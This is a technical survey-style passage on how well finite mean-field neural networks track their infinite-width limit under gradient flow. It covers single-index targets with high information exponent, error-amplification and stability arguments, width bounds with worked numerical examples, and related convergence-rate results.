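A single-index target depends on the input x only through z = w*·x, where w* is an unknown unit vector. The inputs here are standard Gaussian, so z is too, and Hermite polynomials of different degrees in z are uncorrelated. This makes it convenient to expand the target in these polynomials, which include He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. The information exponent k* is the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero coefficient in this expansion. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives examples where k* is 1 for ReLU, 2 for |z| and k for He_k.

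Take the target He_k(w*·x), and let every neuron have a unit weight vector w and the same activation He_k. The correlation between a neuron and the target is

E[He_k(w·x) He_k(w*·x)] = k! (w·w*)^k.

Let α = |w·w*| be the neuron's alignment. In 100 dimensions a random neuron has α of about 0.1, so for k = 4 its correlation with the target is only a ten-thousandth of the maximum. The pull towards w* is proportional to the derivative of this correlation. In suitable units of time, and while α is small,

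dα/dt ≈ α^(k−1).

For k = 2, alignment grows exponentially, and a neuron gets from 1/√d to order one in a time of about ½ ln d. For k > 2 the solution is

1/α(t)^(k−2) = 1/α(0)^(k−2) − (k − 2)t,

so the same journey takes about d^((k−2)/2)/(k − 2). With d = 100, that is 2.3 units of time for k = 2 and 50 for k = 4. With d = 10,000 the times are 4.6 and 5,000.

For k > 2, the neurons also leave the plateau at very different times. When k = 4, a neuron with three times the initial alignment of another escapes in one-ninth of the time.

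The plateau depends on the training method as well as the target. Transforming the labels before training can lower the information exponent. For example, squaring the labels of a He₄ target produces a degree-2 part. The results below concern gradient flow on the original labels.

### The error equation

The proof again pairs each neuron with its ideal partner from the infinite network. Let Δᵢ now be the vector from the partner to the real neuron. Subtracting the two velocities gives

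dΔᵢ/dt = DᵢΔᵢ − (1/m) Σⱼ HᵢⱼΔⱼ + εᵢ.

The matrix Dᵢ is the derivative of a neuron's velocity with respect to its own position. It describes the local curvature of the landscape Ψ, so the gap widens on a ridge and narrows in a valley.

The matrices Hᵢⱼ describe the interaction between neurons. Suppose that neuron j has strayed and the network's output is now too high on some inputs. Gradient descent responds by pushing all the neurons to lower the output there, including those that were in the right place. If this were the only effect, the mean squared gap could never grow. Apart from a correction for keeping the weights on the sphere,

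d/dt (1/m) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|² = −2 E[((1/m) Σᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x) x·Δᵢ)²],

and the right side is never positive.

The last term, εᵢ, is new error. Having only m neurons contributes at most about d^(3/2)/√m, and having only n training examples contributes about √(d/n), both up to logarithms. εᵢ also includes the equation's quadratic terms in the gaps, which are negligible as long as the gaps stay small.

The Grönwall bound is very loose here because it uses a single worst-case rate, while neurons leave the plateau at different times and most are far from the worst case at any given moment. Glasgow and colleagues instead work out how much each neuron amplifies an error over its whole trajectory, then account for the interactions between neurons.

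### Why the plateau does little harm

Consider the gap in alignment, δα, between a neuron and its partner, ignoring interactions and new errors. Its growth rate is the derivative of the neuron's speed with respect to α. Since the speed is v = α^(k−1), this derivative is

dv/dα = (k − 1) α^(k−2) = (k − 1) v/α.

A neuron that moves slowly therefore also amplifies errors slowly. Glasgow and colleagues call this property "self-concordance". It gives

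(1/δα) d(δα)/dt = (k − 1) × (1/α) dα/dt,

which says that in relative terms the gap grows k − 1 times as fast as the alignment. Integrating from time s to time t,

δα(t)/δα(s) = (α(t)/α(s))^(k−1).

The formula depends on the change in alignment, not on time. A typical neuron's alignment grows from 1/√d to about 1, so an early error grows by a factor of about d^((k−1)/2). Errors in the other directions grow no faster, up to constants.

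For k = 4 and d = 100, α takes 49.5 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 1 in the simplified equation. The gap grows by a factor of 1,000 over that time, but only by a factor of 8 in the first 37.5 units, when α rises to 0.2. The growth rate of the gap is 0.03 at the start and reaches 3 only at the end. A Grönwall bound that used the rate 3 throughout would give a factor of e^148.5, or more than 10⁶⁴.

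For neurons that start much closer to the equator, the set of directions at right angles to w*, the ratio α(t)/α(s) could in principle become far larger than √d, but their gap still grows by at most a polynomial factor in time. A neuron with alignment α needs a time of order 1/α^(k−2) to double α. If less time has passed, its gap has grown by at most a factor of 2^(k−1). If more has passed, α cannot have been very small, and the gap has grown by a factor of order at most (t − s)^((k−1)/(k−2)).

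This last step fails for k = 2, because every neuron's alignment, however small, grows at the same exponential rate, and so does the neuron's gap. If training takes time polynomial in d, a few neurons that start exponentially close to the equator amplify errors exponentially.

### How neurons could pass errors to one another

Bounding each neuron's own amplification is not enough, because interactions can pass errors between neurons. Suppose one neuron leaves the plateau and multiplies its error by 1,000. The interaction term then passes some of that error to a neuron still on the plateau. When the second neuron leaves, it multiplies the error it received by another factor of 1,000, and it can pass the result to a third. If no error were lost between neurons, five in a row would multiply it by 10¹⁵. The total error could therefore grow exponentially even though each neuron amplifies error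 by at most a polynomial factor.

On its own, the interaction term can only reduce the mean squared gap, but this no longer holds once curvature stretches different neurons' gaps at different times.

Glasgow and colleagues rule out such chains with a stability assumption. Let J(w; t, s) be the matrix that turns a small displacement of neuron w at time s into its displacement at time t, given the local curvature along the way. The assumption has two parts:

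- The largest J, and the average of its square over neurons, are at most polynomial in d and the training time T.
- Displace any one neuron w′ by one unit at time s, and take the size of J(w; t, s)H(w, w′) applied to that displacement. Its average, counting only neurons w that are still further than τ from the target direction at time t, is at most a power of 1/τ divided by T.

The second part limits how much error the neurons still on their way can receive, so their average gap is at most about a constant times the whole network's average gap over the training so far, plus their own amplified sampling error.

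This can be proved for the single-index target because the interaction between neurons is weak enough to cancel the amplification of errors. The interaction between two neurons is proportional to roughly the (k − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between them. Before the neurons converge, they are spread widely over the sphere and a typical cosine is 1/√d, so the interaction is about d^(−(k−1)/2), which offsets the amplification of d^((k−1)/2). With k = 4 and d = 100, a neuron multiplies errors by up to 1,000 but receives only about a thousandth of another neuron's error.

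The cancellation leaves the average of α^(k−1) over the neurons that have not yet converged. This average is about 1/T because the neurons leave the plateau at times spread across the whole training period, so only about a 1/T fraction of them are escaping at any moment.

For k = 2, by contrast, the escape time depends only on the logarithm of the initial alignment, so nearly all the neurons escape together. At that moment the average is of order one and the assumption fails. Glasgow and colleagues believe that a time-varying version of the assumption would avoid this problem, but their theorem does not cover k* = 2.

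### Why errors must fade near the target

The stability assumption does not cover neurons that have already reached w* or −w*. These neurons interact strongly with one another and keep receiving errors from the rest for most of training, so the proof also requires their errors to shrink. It assumes local strong convexity, which here means that every neuron close to the target direction is in a locally convex landscape whose curvature is at least proportional to the square root of the current loss.

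Leaving out details, the average gap A then satisfies

dA/dt ≤ −aA + (C/T) ∫₀ᵗ A(s) ds + new error,

where a is the rate at which errors fade. With a = 0, the solution can grow by a factor of about e^√(CT) over the training time. With C = 1 and T = 10,000, that is e¹⁰⁰. If a is positive, the factor is at most e^(C/a) however long T is. For a = 0.1 this is about 22,000, so even weak fading removes the exponential dependence on time.

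However, *a* falls with the loss, so the constant in the theorem is exponential in a power of the inverse target error. The result is polynomial in *d* for a fixed error, but not in the inverse error.

Another technical obstacle is how to measure the total gap. The mean squared gap suits the interactions, but a few neurons with very large gaps can dominate it. The plain average avoids this problem, but interactions can increase it. Suppose all the neurons are at w* except a tenth, which are displaced by one unit in the same direction. The interaction pushes every neuron back at a rate of 0.1. This shrinks the gaps of the displaced neurons but increases those of the other nine tenths, so the average gap initially rises at a rate of 0.08. Glasgow and colleagues fix this by adding to the average a second quantity that falls when the gaps lean in a common direction.

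Constructing that quantity requires further assumptions. In the general version of the theorem, the target may have several neurons, but symmetries of the problem must be able to map any one of them to any other. Two neurons at an angle meet this condition, as does an evenly spaced ring. These cases matter because a common shortcut, training each neuron only to correlate with the labels, fails on some of them. The shortcut removes the interactions between the trained neurons, so when two target neurons are separated by a small angle, all the trained neurons may converge to a direction in between.

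### The theorem and its width

For single-index targets, the assumptions follow from these conditions:

- The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the label noise has variance at most 1.
- The network has mean-field scaling, with fixed and equal outgoing weights. The incoming weights start uniformly on the unit sphere and training keeps them there.
- The activation σ is a polynomial and the target is σ(w*·x), so the network already has the right activation and has to learn only the direction.
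- σ is even, its Hermite coefficients are non-negative, and its information exponent k* is at least 4. (If σ were not even, half of the neurons could get stuck on the wrong side of the equator.)

Let T be the time at which the infinite network first reaches a mean squared error of δ². Glasgow and colleagues prove that T is at most of order

d^((k*−2)/2) / δ^(k*−1).

The power of δ in the time bound comes from the neurons that align last with the target direction. To reach the error δ², all but a fraction of about δ of the neurons must align. The last of these start with an alignment of only about δ/√d, so by the plateau formula they need a time of order (√d/δ)^(k*−2). The neurons that have already aligned also reproduce most of the target, which weakens the gradient on the rest by a further factor of about δ. For k* = 4, halving δ therefore multiplies the time bound by eight.

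Now suppose that d is large enough for the given δ and σ, and that

m ≥ d^(13k*) and n ≥ d^(11k*).

Then with high probability the function error is at most 3δ² at every time up to T. The finite network also learns the target, with a mean squared error of at most 3δ² at time T.

For k* = 4, the required width is d⁵². At d = 32, the dimension used in several of the paper's simulations, this is about 2 × 10⁷⁸ neurons, and the required number of examples is about 2 × 10⁶⁶. These figures are only illustrative, since the theorem applies to sufficiently large d, without an explicit threshold.

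As in the NTK proofs, new error falls only like 1/√m, so any loose factor in the error bound is squared when solving for m. The stability assumption limits both the largest amplification and its mean square, and the proof bounds both by J = d^(k*−1), the square of a typical neuron's amplification. This is pessimistic, since few neurons are escaping at the same time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proof needs √m to exceed J⁵T³d², which gives a width of d^(13k*−12) that the theorem rounds up.

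Much of that width is needed to keep the quadratic terms negligible. In the general theorem, the final function error is only of order J⁴T²d/m. If keeping this error small were the only constraint, a width of about d^(5k*−5) would be enough.

| Width at d = 32 and k* = 4 | Formula | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the theorem | d⁵² | 2 × 10⁷⁸ |
| Used in the proof, before rounding up | d⁴⁰ | 2 × 10⁶⁰ |
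| From the final error bound alone | d¹⁵ | 4 × 10²² |
| Tested in simulations | | 4,096 to 32,768 |

At moderate d, the exponential bound can be smaller than the polynomial one. With L = 1, T = d and a function error of 0.01, the Grönwall width of 100e^T is about 8 × 10¹⁵ at d = 32, and it overtakes the polynomial bound of d⁵² only at about d = 290. A larger L would move the crossover to a smaller d, but the new theorem's advantage is that its width grows polynomially rather than exponentially with d.

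A kernel method needs about d^p examples to learn the degree-p part of a target, while the exponent in this theorem depends only on k*. When k* = 4, that exponent is 44, so the theorem proves an advantage over kernels only for targets with parts of degree higher than 44.

Learning such targets may not require so many neurons. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) analyses a different training procedure for a broad class of targets that depend on a few directions. It proves that a width constant up to logarithmic factors can be enough, with a number of examples only slightly larger than d. The proof by Glasgow and colleagues requires a huge width to guarantee that ordinary gradient flow tracks the limit.

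### Simulations with a wider network as the limit

Nobody can simulate an infinite network, so Glasgow and colleagues used a network of 65,536 neurons in its place. They compared it with networks of 4,096 to 32,768 neurons. Each smaller network started with a subset of the large network's neurons and trained on the same examples in the same batches. This let them measure the function error and track each neuron alongside its counterpart in the large network.

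They ran six problems, three times each. The table lists the assumptions that, in their judgement, each problem violates.

| Target | d | Violated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| He₄ of one direction | 32 | none |
| He₄ averaged over a circle of directions | 64 | local strong convexity |
| 0.8 He₄ + 0.6 He₆ of one direction, with activation He₄ + He₆ | 32 | local strong convexity, symmetry |
| Average of He₄ over six random directions | 64 | symmetry |
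| Parity of four bits | 32 | symmetry, possibly stability |
| 0.25 × one bit + 0.75 × parity of four bits | 64 | symmetry, stability |

In all six problems, the function error fell at least in proportion to 1/m, starting from the smallest width tested. It also fell almost steadily during training, the opposite of what one would expect from an exponential bound. The square of the average gap between neurons and their partners also fell like 1/m, but it grew roughly linearly over time. Evidently, a network's output can stay close to the limit while its neurons slowly move away from their partners.

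Violating the assumptions made no visible difference. Glasgow and colleagues looked for a target that depends on a few directions and for which tracking fails, but did not find one. They conjecture that in all these problems the function error is at most a polynomial in d and t, divided by m.

These results are good evidence that far less width is needed than the theorem requires. However, each problem was tested at only one input dimension d, so the experiments don't show how the error grows with d. The network that stands in for the limit is also only twice as wide as the largest network tested, and it contains all of that network's neurons. Even without training, the mean squared difference between the average over a subset of m neurons and the average over all M neurons in the stand-in is proportional to 1/m − 1/M. Increasing the width eightfold, from 4,096 to 32,768 neurons, reduces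 this quantity by a factor of 15. If the measured error falls faster than 1/m, the comparison itself could therefore be part of the reason.

The simulations suggest which assumptions a better proof could drop. Local strong convexity can hold only if the target is built from finitely many separate neurons. It fails for the circle and when the activation does not match the target, as is usual in practice. In these cases Glasgow and colleagues do not expect the gaps between individual neurons to stay bounded, so a proof would have to control the function error directly. They think the first part of the stability assumption, polynomial amplification, is close to necessary, but they call the need for the second part "mysterious".

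They would expect a network of polynomial width to deviate from its limit if a constant fraction of the neurons were drawn exponentially close to a saddle. They speculate that adding a very small amount of noise might prevent this. The general problem remains open, and *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) still lists plateaus whose length depends on d among the cases that need new techniques.

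### An infinite network that learns too fast

The requirement that the weights stay on the sphere is more than a convenience of the proof. Glasgow and colleagues give an example in which tracking fails without it, even for a simple single-index target.

When the weights can change in length as well as direction and the activation is homogeneous, a neuron with longer weights has a larger output. For a target with information exponent k > 2, a network of polynomial width should still need a time of about d^((k−2)/2), because its typical neurons start with an alignment of 1/√d.

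The infinite network learns faster because it contains neurons with every possible initial alignment, including some with an alignment of d^(−1/k), which is far above the typical value when d is large. These neurons turn towards w* in a time of order d^((k−2)/k). They make up only a fraction of about exp(−d^((k−2)/k)) of the network, up to constants in the exponent, so at first they contribute almost nothing to the output. Once aligned, they grow exponentially in length. After a further time of order d^((k−2)/k), they are long enough to make up for their rarity, and the infinite network has learned the target.

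For k = 4 and d = 10,000, the infinite network takes a time of order 100, while a network of polynomial width takes a time of order 10,000. The infinite network is faster because it contains neurons with an initial alignment of 0.1, ten times the typical value. For random directions, an alignment this large is ten standard deviations from the mean and occurs in roughly one neuron in 10²³. As d grows, the fraction of such neurons shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in d, so a network of polynomial width almost certainly contains none.

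For most of the period between these two times, the infinite network has learned the target while the finite one is still on the plateau, so the function error is about as large as the target itself. The finite network may later learn the target well, but the mean-field limit gives the wrong time for when it does.

The same thing can happen if the weights stay on the sphere but the outgoing weights train without a bound, since a rare neuron can then gain influence through its outgoing weight. The problem does not arise if the weights stay on the sphere and the outgoing weights are fixed and of similar size, even if they are not all equal. No neuron can then contribute much more than its share of 1/m, so a group of neurons too rare to appear in the finite network has almost no effect on the infinite one.

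## When the loss falls fast enough, the error stays bounded

The theorem for single-index targets gives a useful bound through a long plateau, but not through the long period afterward when a small loss slowly shrinks, because its constant is exponential in a power of the inverse target error. Glasgow and Bruna bound the function error at all times and for any target error, without adding noise or assuming that the landscape is convex near the target. Their main condition is that the infinite-width network's loss falls faster than t^(−2).

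The network has mean-field scaling, a smooth activation σ and fixed, equal outgoing weights. The incoming weights can be free or confined to the unit sphere. Let ℓ(t) = E(f − f*)² be the mean squared error of the infinite-width network f, where f* is the target without label noise. A constant C ≥ 1 bounds the derivatives of the activation and the spread of the data.

### Curvature fades with the residual

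In the error equation of the previous section, the gap between a neuron and its ideal partner widens only where the landscape Ψ has a ridge. For this network,

Ψ(w) = E[σ(w·x)(f(x) − f*(x))].

Differentiating twice with respect to w changes the factor σ but does not affect the residual f − f*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the curvature of the landscape that a neuron moves on is therefore at most C√ℓ(t). Confining the weights to the sphere adds a term with a bound of the same kind. As the network's error goes to zero, the whole landscape flattens, including its ridges. At a loss of 0.0001, for example, the curvature is at most 0.01C.

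The interaction between neurons can only shrink the root-mean-square gap Δ, so

dΔ/dt ≤ C√ℓ(t) Δ + new error.

The error's relative growth rate is at most C√ℓ, which shrinks as the loss ℓ falls. By the Grönwall inequality, an early error therefore grows by a factor of at most exp(C∫√ℓ dt). The table gives this factor for C = 1 and ℓ(t) = (1 + t)^(−c).

| Decay of the loss | Growth by t = 100 | Growth by t = 10,000 |
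|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 7 × 10⁷ | 10⁸⁶ |
| c = 2 | 101 | 10,001 |
| c = 3 | 6.1 | 7.2 |

A constant growth rate of 1 would give a factor of 3 × 10⁴³ by t = 100. For c = 3, the factor never exceeds e², or about 7.4. It stays bounded only when c is above 2, because otherwise the integral of t^(−c/2) diverges.

A neuron's speed is also at most C√ℓ(t), by the same argument. If the integral is finite, every neuron travels a finite distance and converges, and the final distribution of neurons reproduces the target exactly. So the integral can be finite only for targets that some distribution of neurons represents.

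### Weights that drift while the output stays put

New error keeps entering at a rate of about √(d/m), so limiting the growth of old errors is not enough. After time t, the gap could be as large as t√(d/m) times the growth factor, and the resulting bound on the function error grows like t². If we ignore d and the growth factor, the guarantee for a network with a million neurons would fail at about t = 1,000.

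Glasgow and Bruna use two small linear examples to show that the weights really can drift this way, and that the output need not follow. Late in training the curvature is negligible. Consider a displacement X along a single direction in weight space, which obeys

dX/dt = −λX + √λ ε.

A displacement of X changes the output by √λ X, so λ measures how sensitive the output is to this direction. The constant ε is the sampling error in the output that comes from having only m neurons. Gradient descent turns an output error into a push on the weights by multiplying it by the sensitivity, which gives the term √λ ε. Starting from zero, the solution is

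X(t) = (ε/√λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

With ε = 0.01 and λ = 10⁻⁶, the displacement X approaches 10 over a few million units of time. A smaller λ would let it go further, so no bound on X holds for every λ. But the change in the output is √λ X, which never exceeds ε, so the weights can move far only in directions that hardly affect the output.

The drift is partly helpful because the push acts against the sampling error, so the output's remaining deviation from the limit is ε − √λ X = εe^(−λt). Training slowly removes the error that came from drawing too few neurons, and the weights have to move far to remove it in insensitive directions.

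If the final distribution of neurons is spread out, Glasgow and Bruna expect infinitely many such directions, whose sensitivities approach zero. So they doubt that the weights of a finite network stay close to the limit for all time, and their theorem bounds only the function error.

### Tracking the limit, then relying on the loss

The full error equation also has terms that are quadratic in the gaps. Write ε for the size of the new error, about 1/√m without d and other factors. The gaps are then at most about εt, the quadratic terms about ε²t², and their accumulated effect by time t about ε²t³. This stays below ε only while

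t < ε^(−1/3), or roughly m^(1/6).

The proof covers training only up to that time, which is 10 for a million neurons and 100 for 10¹² neurons.

After that, the argument relies instead on the fact that gradient flow never raises the finite network's loss. At time m^(1/6), the infinite network's loss is about m^(−c/6), and the finite network is still close to it, so the finite network's loss is small too. From then on, both outputs stay near the target, and hence near each other, even though the two sets of neurons may be moving quite differently.

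The result assumes that the loss is at most 1 during a burn-in time B and at most (t + 1 − B)^(−c) afterwards, with c above 2. Training is gradient flow on the expected loss. If m is larger than d by a sufficient factor, which depends on C, B and c, then with high probability the function error at every time is at most of order

(F d/m)^(min(c,6)/6), with F = exp(20C(B + c/(c − 2))),

up to logarithms and further factors that depend on C. For c of 6 or more the error falls like 1/m, the rate for independent draws. If the integral of √ℓ is finite and nothing else is known, the proof gives (d/m)^(1/3). (The informal version of the theorem prints d^(1/3)/m for this case, which is a much stronger claim than the proof supports.)

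If we ignore F and d, a function error of 0.01 requires 10,000 neurons when c = 3 and 100 when c = 6. At exactly c = 2, the growth factor is a power of t, and a separate calculation gives an error of order m^(−1/(3+5C)). Even with C = 1, an error of 0.01 then requires 10¹⁶ neurons.

The theorem also covers gradient descent with step size η on a fixed set of n examples. The finite sample adds an error of order (d/n)^(1/4), and the step size adds one of order √η, again omitting constants. Keeping each near 0.01 takes about 10⁸d examples and a step size of 10⁻⁴.

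### What the factor F does to the width

With C = B = 1 and c = 3, F is e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴. A function error of 0.01 then requires a width of about 5 × 10³⁸ times d, rather than 10,000. With c = 6, F is e⁵⁰ and the width is about 5 × 10²³ times d.

Setting C = 1 is also optimistic, because the proof requires C to be at least eleven times the size of certain derivatives of the kernel E[σ(w·x)σ(w′·x)]. If those derivatives are of size 1, C is 11 and F is about 10³⁸².

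Part of this comes from the last step of the proof, which replaces a factor of S¹⁰ with e^(10CS) to get a tidier formula. Here S is B + c/(c − 2), which is 4 in the example with c = 3. Keeping S¹⁰ gives 4¹⁰e⁴⁰, about 2 × 10²³, which is eleven orders of magnitude smaller. The growth of the squared gap accounts for only e⁸, or about 3,000. Most of the rest arises because the proof has to stop tracking earlier when the gaps are larger, and the loss is still higher at that point.

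For a moderate target error, a cruder argument works far better. It uses the ordinary Grönwall bound to track the finite network until the limit's loss reaches the target error, then relies on the fact that the finite network's loss cannot rise. The table compares the two arguments for c = 3, with both growth constants set to 1 and d left out.

| Target error | Time the limit needs | Width from the Grönwall bound | Width from the new bound |
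|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.6 | 10⁴ | 5 × 10³⁸ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 22 | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁴² |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 3 × 10⁴⁹ | 5 × 10⁴⁶ |

The width required by the new bound grows as a power of the inverse target error, while the width required by the Grönwall bound grows exponentially in a power of the inverse target error. The new bound requires less width only once the target error falls to around one in a million.

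The burn-in time B enters F as e^(20CB). On a plateau the loss stays near its initial value, so √ℓ stays near 1 and the growth rate does not fade. The theorem is therefore no better than the Grönwall bound during the plateau. For a target with information exponent 2, the burn-in time is about ½ ln d, so e^(20CB) is about d^(10C). This factor is polynomial in d but too large to be practical. With C = 1, it is about 10²⁰ for d = 100 and 10⁴⁰ for d = 10,000.

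For an information exponent of 4, the burn-in time is about d/2, so the factor is exponential in d and reaches about 10⁴³⁴ at d = 100. The theorem in the previous section therefore covers plateaus of polynomial length at a fixed target error, while this one covers small target errors after a short plateau. Neither covers a long plateau combined with a small target error.

### Taking the width to infinity first

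An earlier line of work reached a cleaner conclusion under a weaker kind of guarantee. Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020), in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, study the scaled deviation

g(t) = √m × (finite output − limit output).

At the start of training the neurons are independent, so the ordinary central limit theorem makes g Gaussian as m grows. Training couples the neurons, but Chen and colleagues show that at any fixed time g still has a limit as m goes to infinity, which satisfies

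g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ Γ(t, s) g(s) ds = ḡ(t).

Here ḡ(t) is the deviation one would get by drawing m fresh neurons from the infinite network at time t, and Γ describes how training responds to past deviations. In the one-direction example above, Γ is the constant λ and ḡ does not change, so the solution is ḡe^(−λt), and training gradually removes the sampling error as before.

Chen and colleagues then let time go to infinity. They assume that the infinite network eventually fits its training data exactly and that the integral of t√ℓ(t) is finite, which holds if the loss falls faster than t^(−4). If both layers train, the time average of g² then tends to zero. Training therefore eventually removes the error at the scale where independent draws would leave an error of order one. With a weight penalty, the infinite network need not fit the data in the limit, and g² then need not vanish. But under conditions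 on the curvature and speed of convergence, its long-run average is no larger than for fresh draws from the final distribution.

This is stronger than Glasgow and Bruna's result in one respect, since they need a loss falling like t^(−6) to get an error of order 1/m, but it gives no width for any particular network. Suppose, for illustration, that the function error were e^t/m². At every fixed time, m times this error goes to zero as m grows, so the deviation in the limit theorem would be zero at all times. Yet a network with a million neurons would have an error above 1 after t = 28. The width needed for the limit to be a good description can grow with time, and a theorem that sends the width to infinity first does not capture this growth.

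The quadratic terms in the error equation vanish in this order of limits. Each gap is of order 1/√m at a fixed time, so the quadratic terms are of order 1/m and go to zero as m grows, even after multiplying by √m. For a given m, they can still eventually dominate. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave the opposite order of limits open. Glasgow and Bruna fix m and bound the error at all times, so they have to control these terms and therefore require faster decay.

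More recent work on fluctuations keeps the training time fixed. In *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, Descours and Lacour (2026) prove a central limit theorem for quantities computed from the neurons, such as a prediction or the loss, under stochastic gradient descent. Under a further condition, they give a formula for the variance, part of which comes from the random initial weights and part from the random choice of training data. One of their examples is a material's thermal diffusivity, estimated from a network trained on temperature measurements.

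Such a formula is useful for error bars. If the limiting standard deviation of a prediction is 2, a network with 10,000 neurons should be off by about 0.02. However, the theorem does not specify how wide the network must be for the Gaussian approximation to be accurate, or whether that width grows with training time.

### Targets that are too rough

Everything above assumes that the infinite network's loss falls fast enough, and for many targets it can't. In *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2020), Wojtowytsch and E prove that for some target with slope at most 1, the loss under mean-field training cannot fall at any power of time faster than

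t^(−4/(d−2)).

This holds at every width, including infinite width, and for any number of examples. In four dimensions the rate is t^(−2), so the condition c > 2 already fails. In ten dimensions the rate is t^(−1/2), and reaching a loss of 0.01 takes a time of order 10,000.

The proof combines two facts. First, under gradient flow, the weights can grow only as the loss falls, so their mean square grows at most in proportion to t. Second, there are functions with bounded slope that a network whose weights have total size κ, in a suitable norm, cannot approximate with a root-mean-square error much below κ^(−2/(d−2)). Setting κ = t and squaring gives the rate.

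*Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* (Na and Yang, 2025) extends the result to targets with r continuous derivatives, for r below d/2. The limiting rate becomes t^(−4r/(d−2r)), which is no faster than t^(−2) when r is at most d/4. In 100 dimensions, the condition therefore fails even for some targets with 25 continuous derivatives.

These are worst cases, and high-dimensional targets can be easier. Wojtowytsch and E trained networks of 1,500 ReLU neurons on two kinds of target in several dimensions. When a distribution of neurons with finite weights could represent the target, the loss curves for different dimensions were almost indistinguishable. For a target built from the maximum of the coordinates, which no such distribution can represent, the loss fell noticeably more slowly as the dimension rose.

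### Rates that can be proved

Positive results are scarcer. Chizat and Bach's theorem assumes that the flow converges and gives no rate. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit and Poon, 2026) extends this type of result to more activations and to models such as attention layers, but it still assumes convergence. The flow would converge if the integral of √ℓ were finite, but that finiteness is what one would like to prove.

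Chen and colleagues cite a proof that the training loss falls exponentially when there are no more examples than input dimensions. That is more than fast enough to keep the error bounded, but most training sets have more examples than input dimensions.

For ReLU networks, Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, prove a rate that depends on how smooth the target is. Both layers train, the inputs are uniform on the sphere, and the target is an even function with β derivatives (in the mean-square sense), plus a large enough constant. If training starts close enough to the target, from a smooth distribution of neurons with positive density in every direction, the loss falls at least as fast as t^(−c) with

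c = 2(β − 1)/d.

The theorem requires β to be at least d + 2, so c is at least 2 + 2/d, which is just fast enough. In two dimensions, c is 3 with four derivatives and 6 with seven. In 100 dimensions, c is only 2.02 with 102 derivatives, and reaching 6 takes 301. At c = 2.02, the term c/(c − 2) is 101, and F is about 10⁸⁸⁶ even with B = C = 1.

Smoothness matters because the loss can fall quickly only if the error starts with very little at high frequencies, and smoothness guarantees this. Chizat and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which each frequency in the error decays separately. If the model has the same short-range behaviour as the ReLU kernel, frequency k decays at a rate proportional to k^(−d) in d dimensions. In two dimensions, frequency 10 therefore takes 100 times as long to disappear as frequency 1, and in 100 dimensions, frequency 2 takes 10³⁰ times as long as frequency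 1.

It is unclear whether the requirement to start near the target is necessary. Finite ReLU networks can have local minima that are not global, which suggests some restriction is needed. But in Chizat and colleagues' experiments on the circle with 800 neurons, training reached the target every time from a start that was not chosen to be close. The rate was slightly faster than the theorem predicts.

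This rate cannot simply be inserted into the width bound, because Glasgow and Bruna assume a smooth activation and fixed outgoing weights. They believe the result extends to training both layers, because a finite integral keeps the weights bounded, but they have not checked all the details. They also think their proof could be adapted to ReLU for neurons confined to the sphere. When neurons can approach zero, the gradients of a ReLU network are too unstable for their method.

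### Measuring the decay

Glasgow and Bruna tested whether the condition holds in practice, using a ReLU network with 32,768 neurons as a stand-in for an infinitely wide one. The targets depended on one input coordinate and had four degrees of smoothness, labeled γ = 1, 2, 4 and 8. They trained both layers up to time 512 and recorded the running integral of √ℓ.

In two dimensions the integral kept growing for γ = 1 and levelled off for the three smoother targets. This agrees with the local theory, which predicts a loss of order t^(−(γ+1)). For γ = 1 that is t^(−2), exactly the borderline rate between a growing integral and a bounded one. In 128 dimensions the integral levelled off for all four targets, at higher values for the rougher ones. A second set of experiments solved the mean-field equation directly for neurons on a two-dimensional sphere. The loss fell fast enough for a smooth target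 distribution but not for a singular one, although training still converged in the singular case.

A run of this length is too short to settle borderline cases. If the loss fell like t^(−2.2), the integral from t = 1 onwards would be 10, and more than half of it would come after t = 512. The experiments also test only the assumption. Glasgow and Bruna report very similar results at twice the width, but they do not measure how the gap between a finite network and its limit depends on width, so the experiments provide no evidence about how pessimistic the factor F is.

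In practical problems, the loss may well fall too slowly for this result to apply. Glasgow and Bruna point to empirical scaling laws, in which the loss on many tasks falls more slowly than t^(−2). They don't know whether a finite network can then move far from its limit or whether only the proof fails, and they have neither a weaker sufficient condition nor a counterexample.
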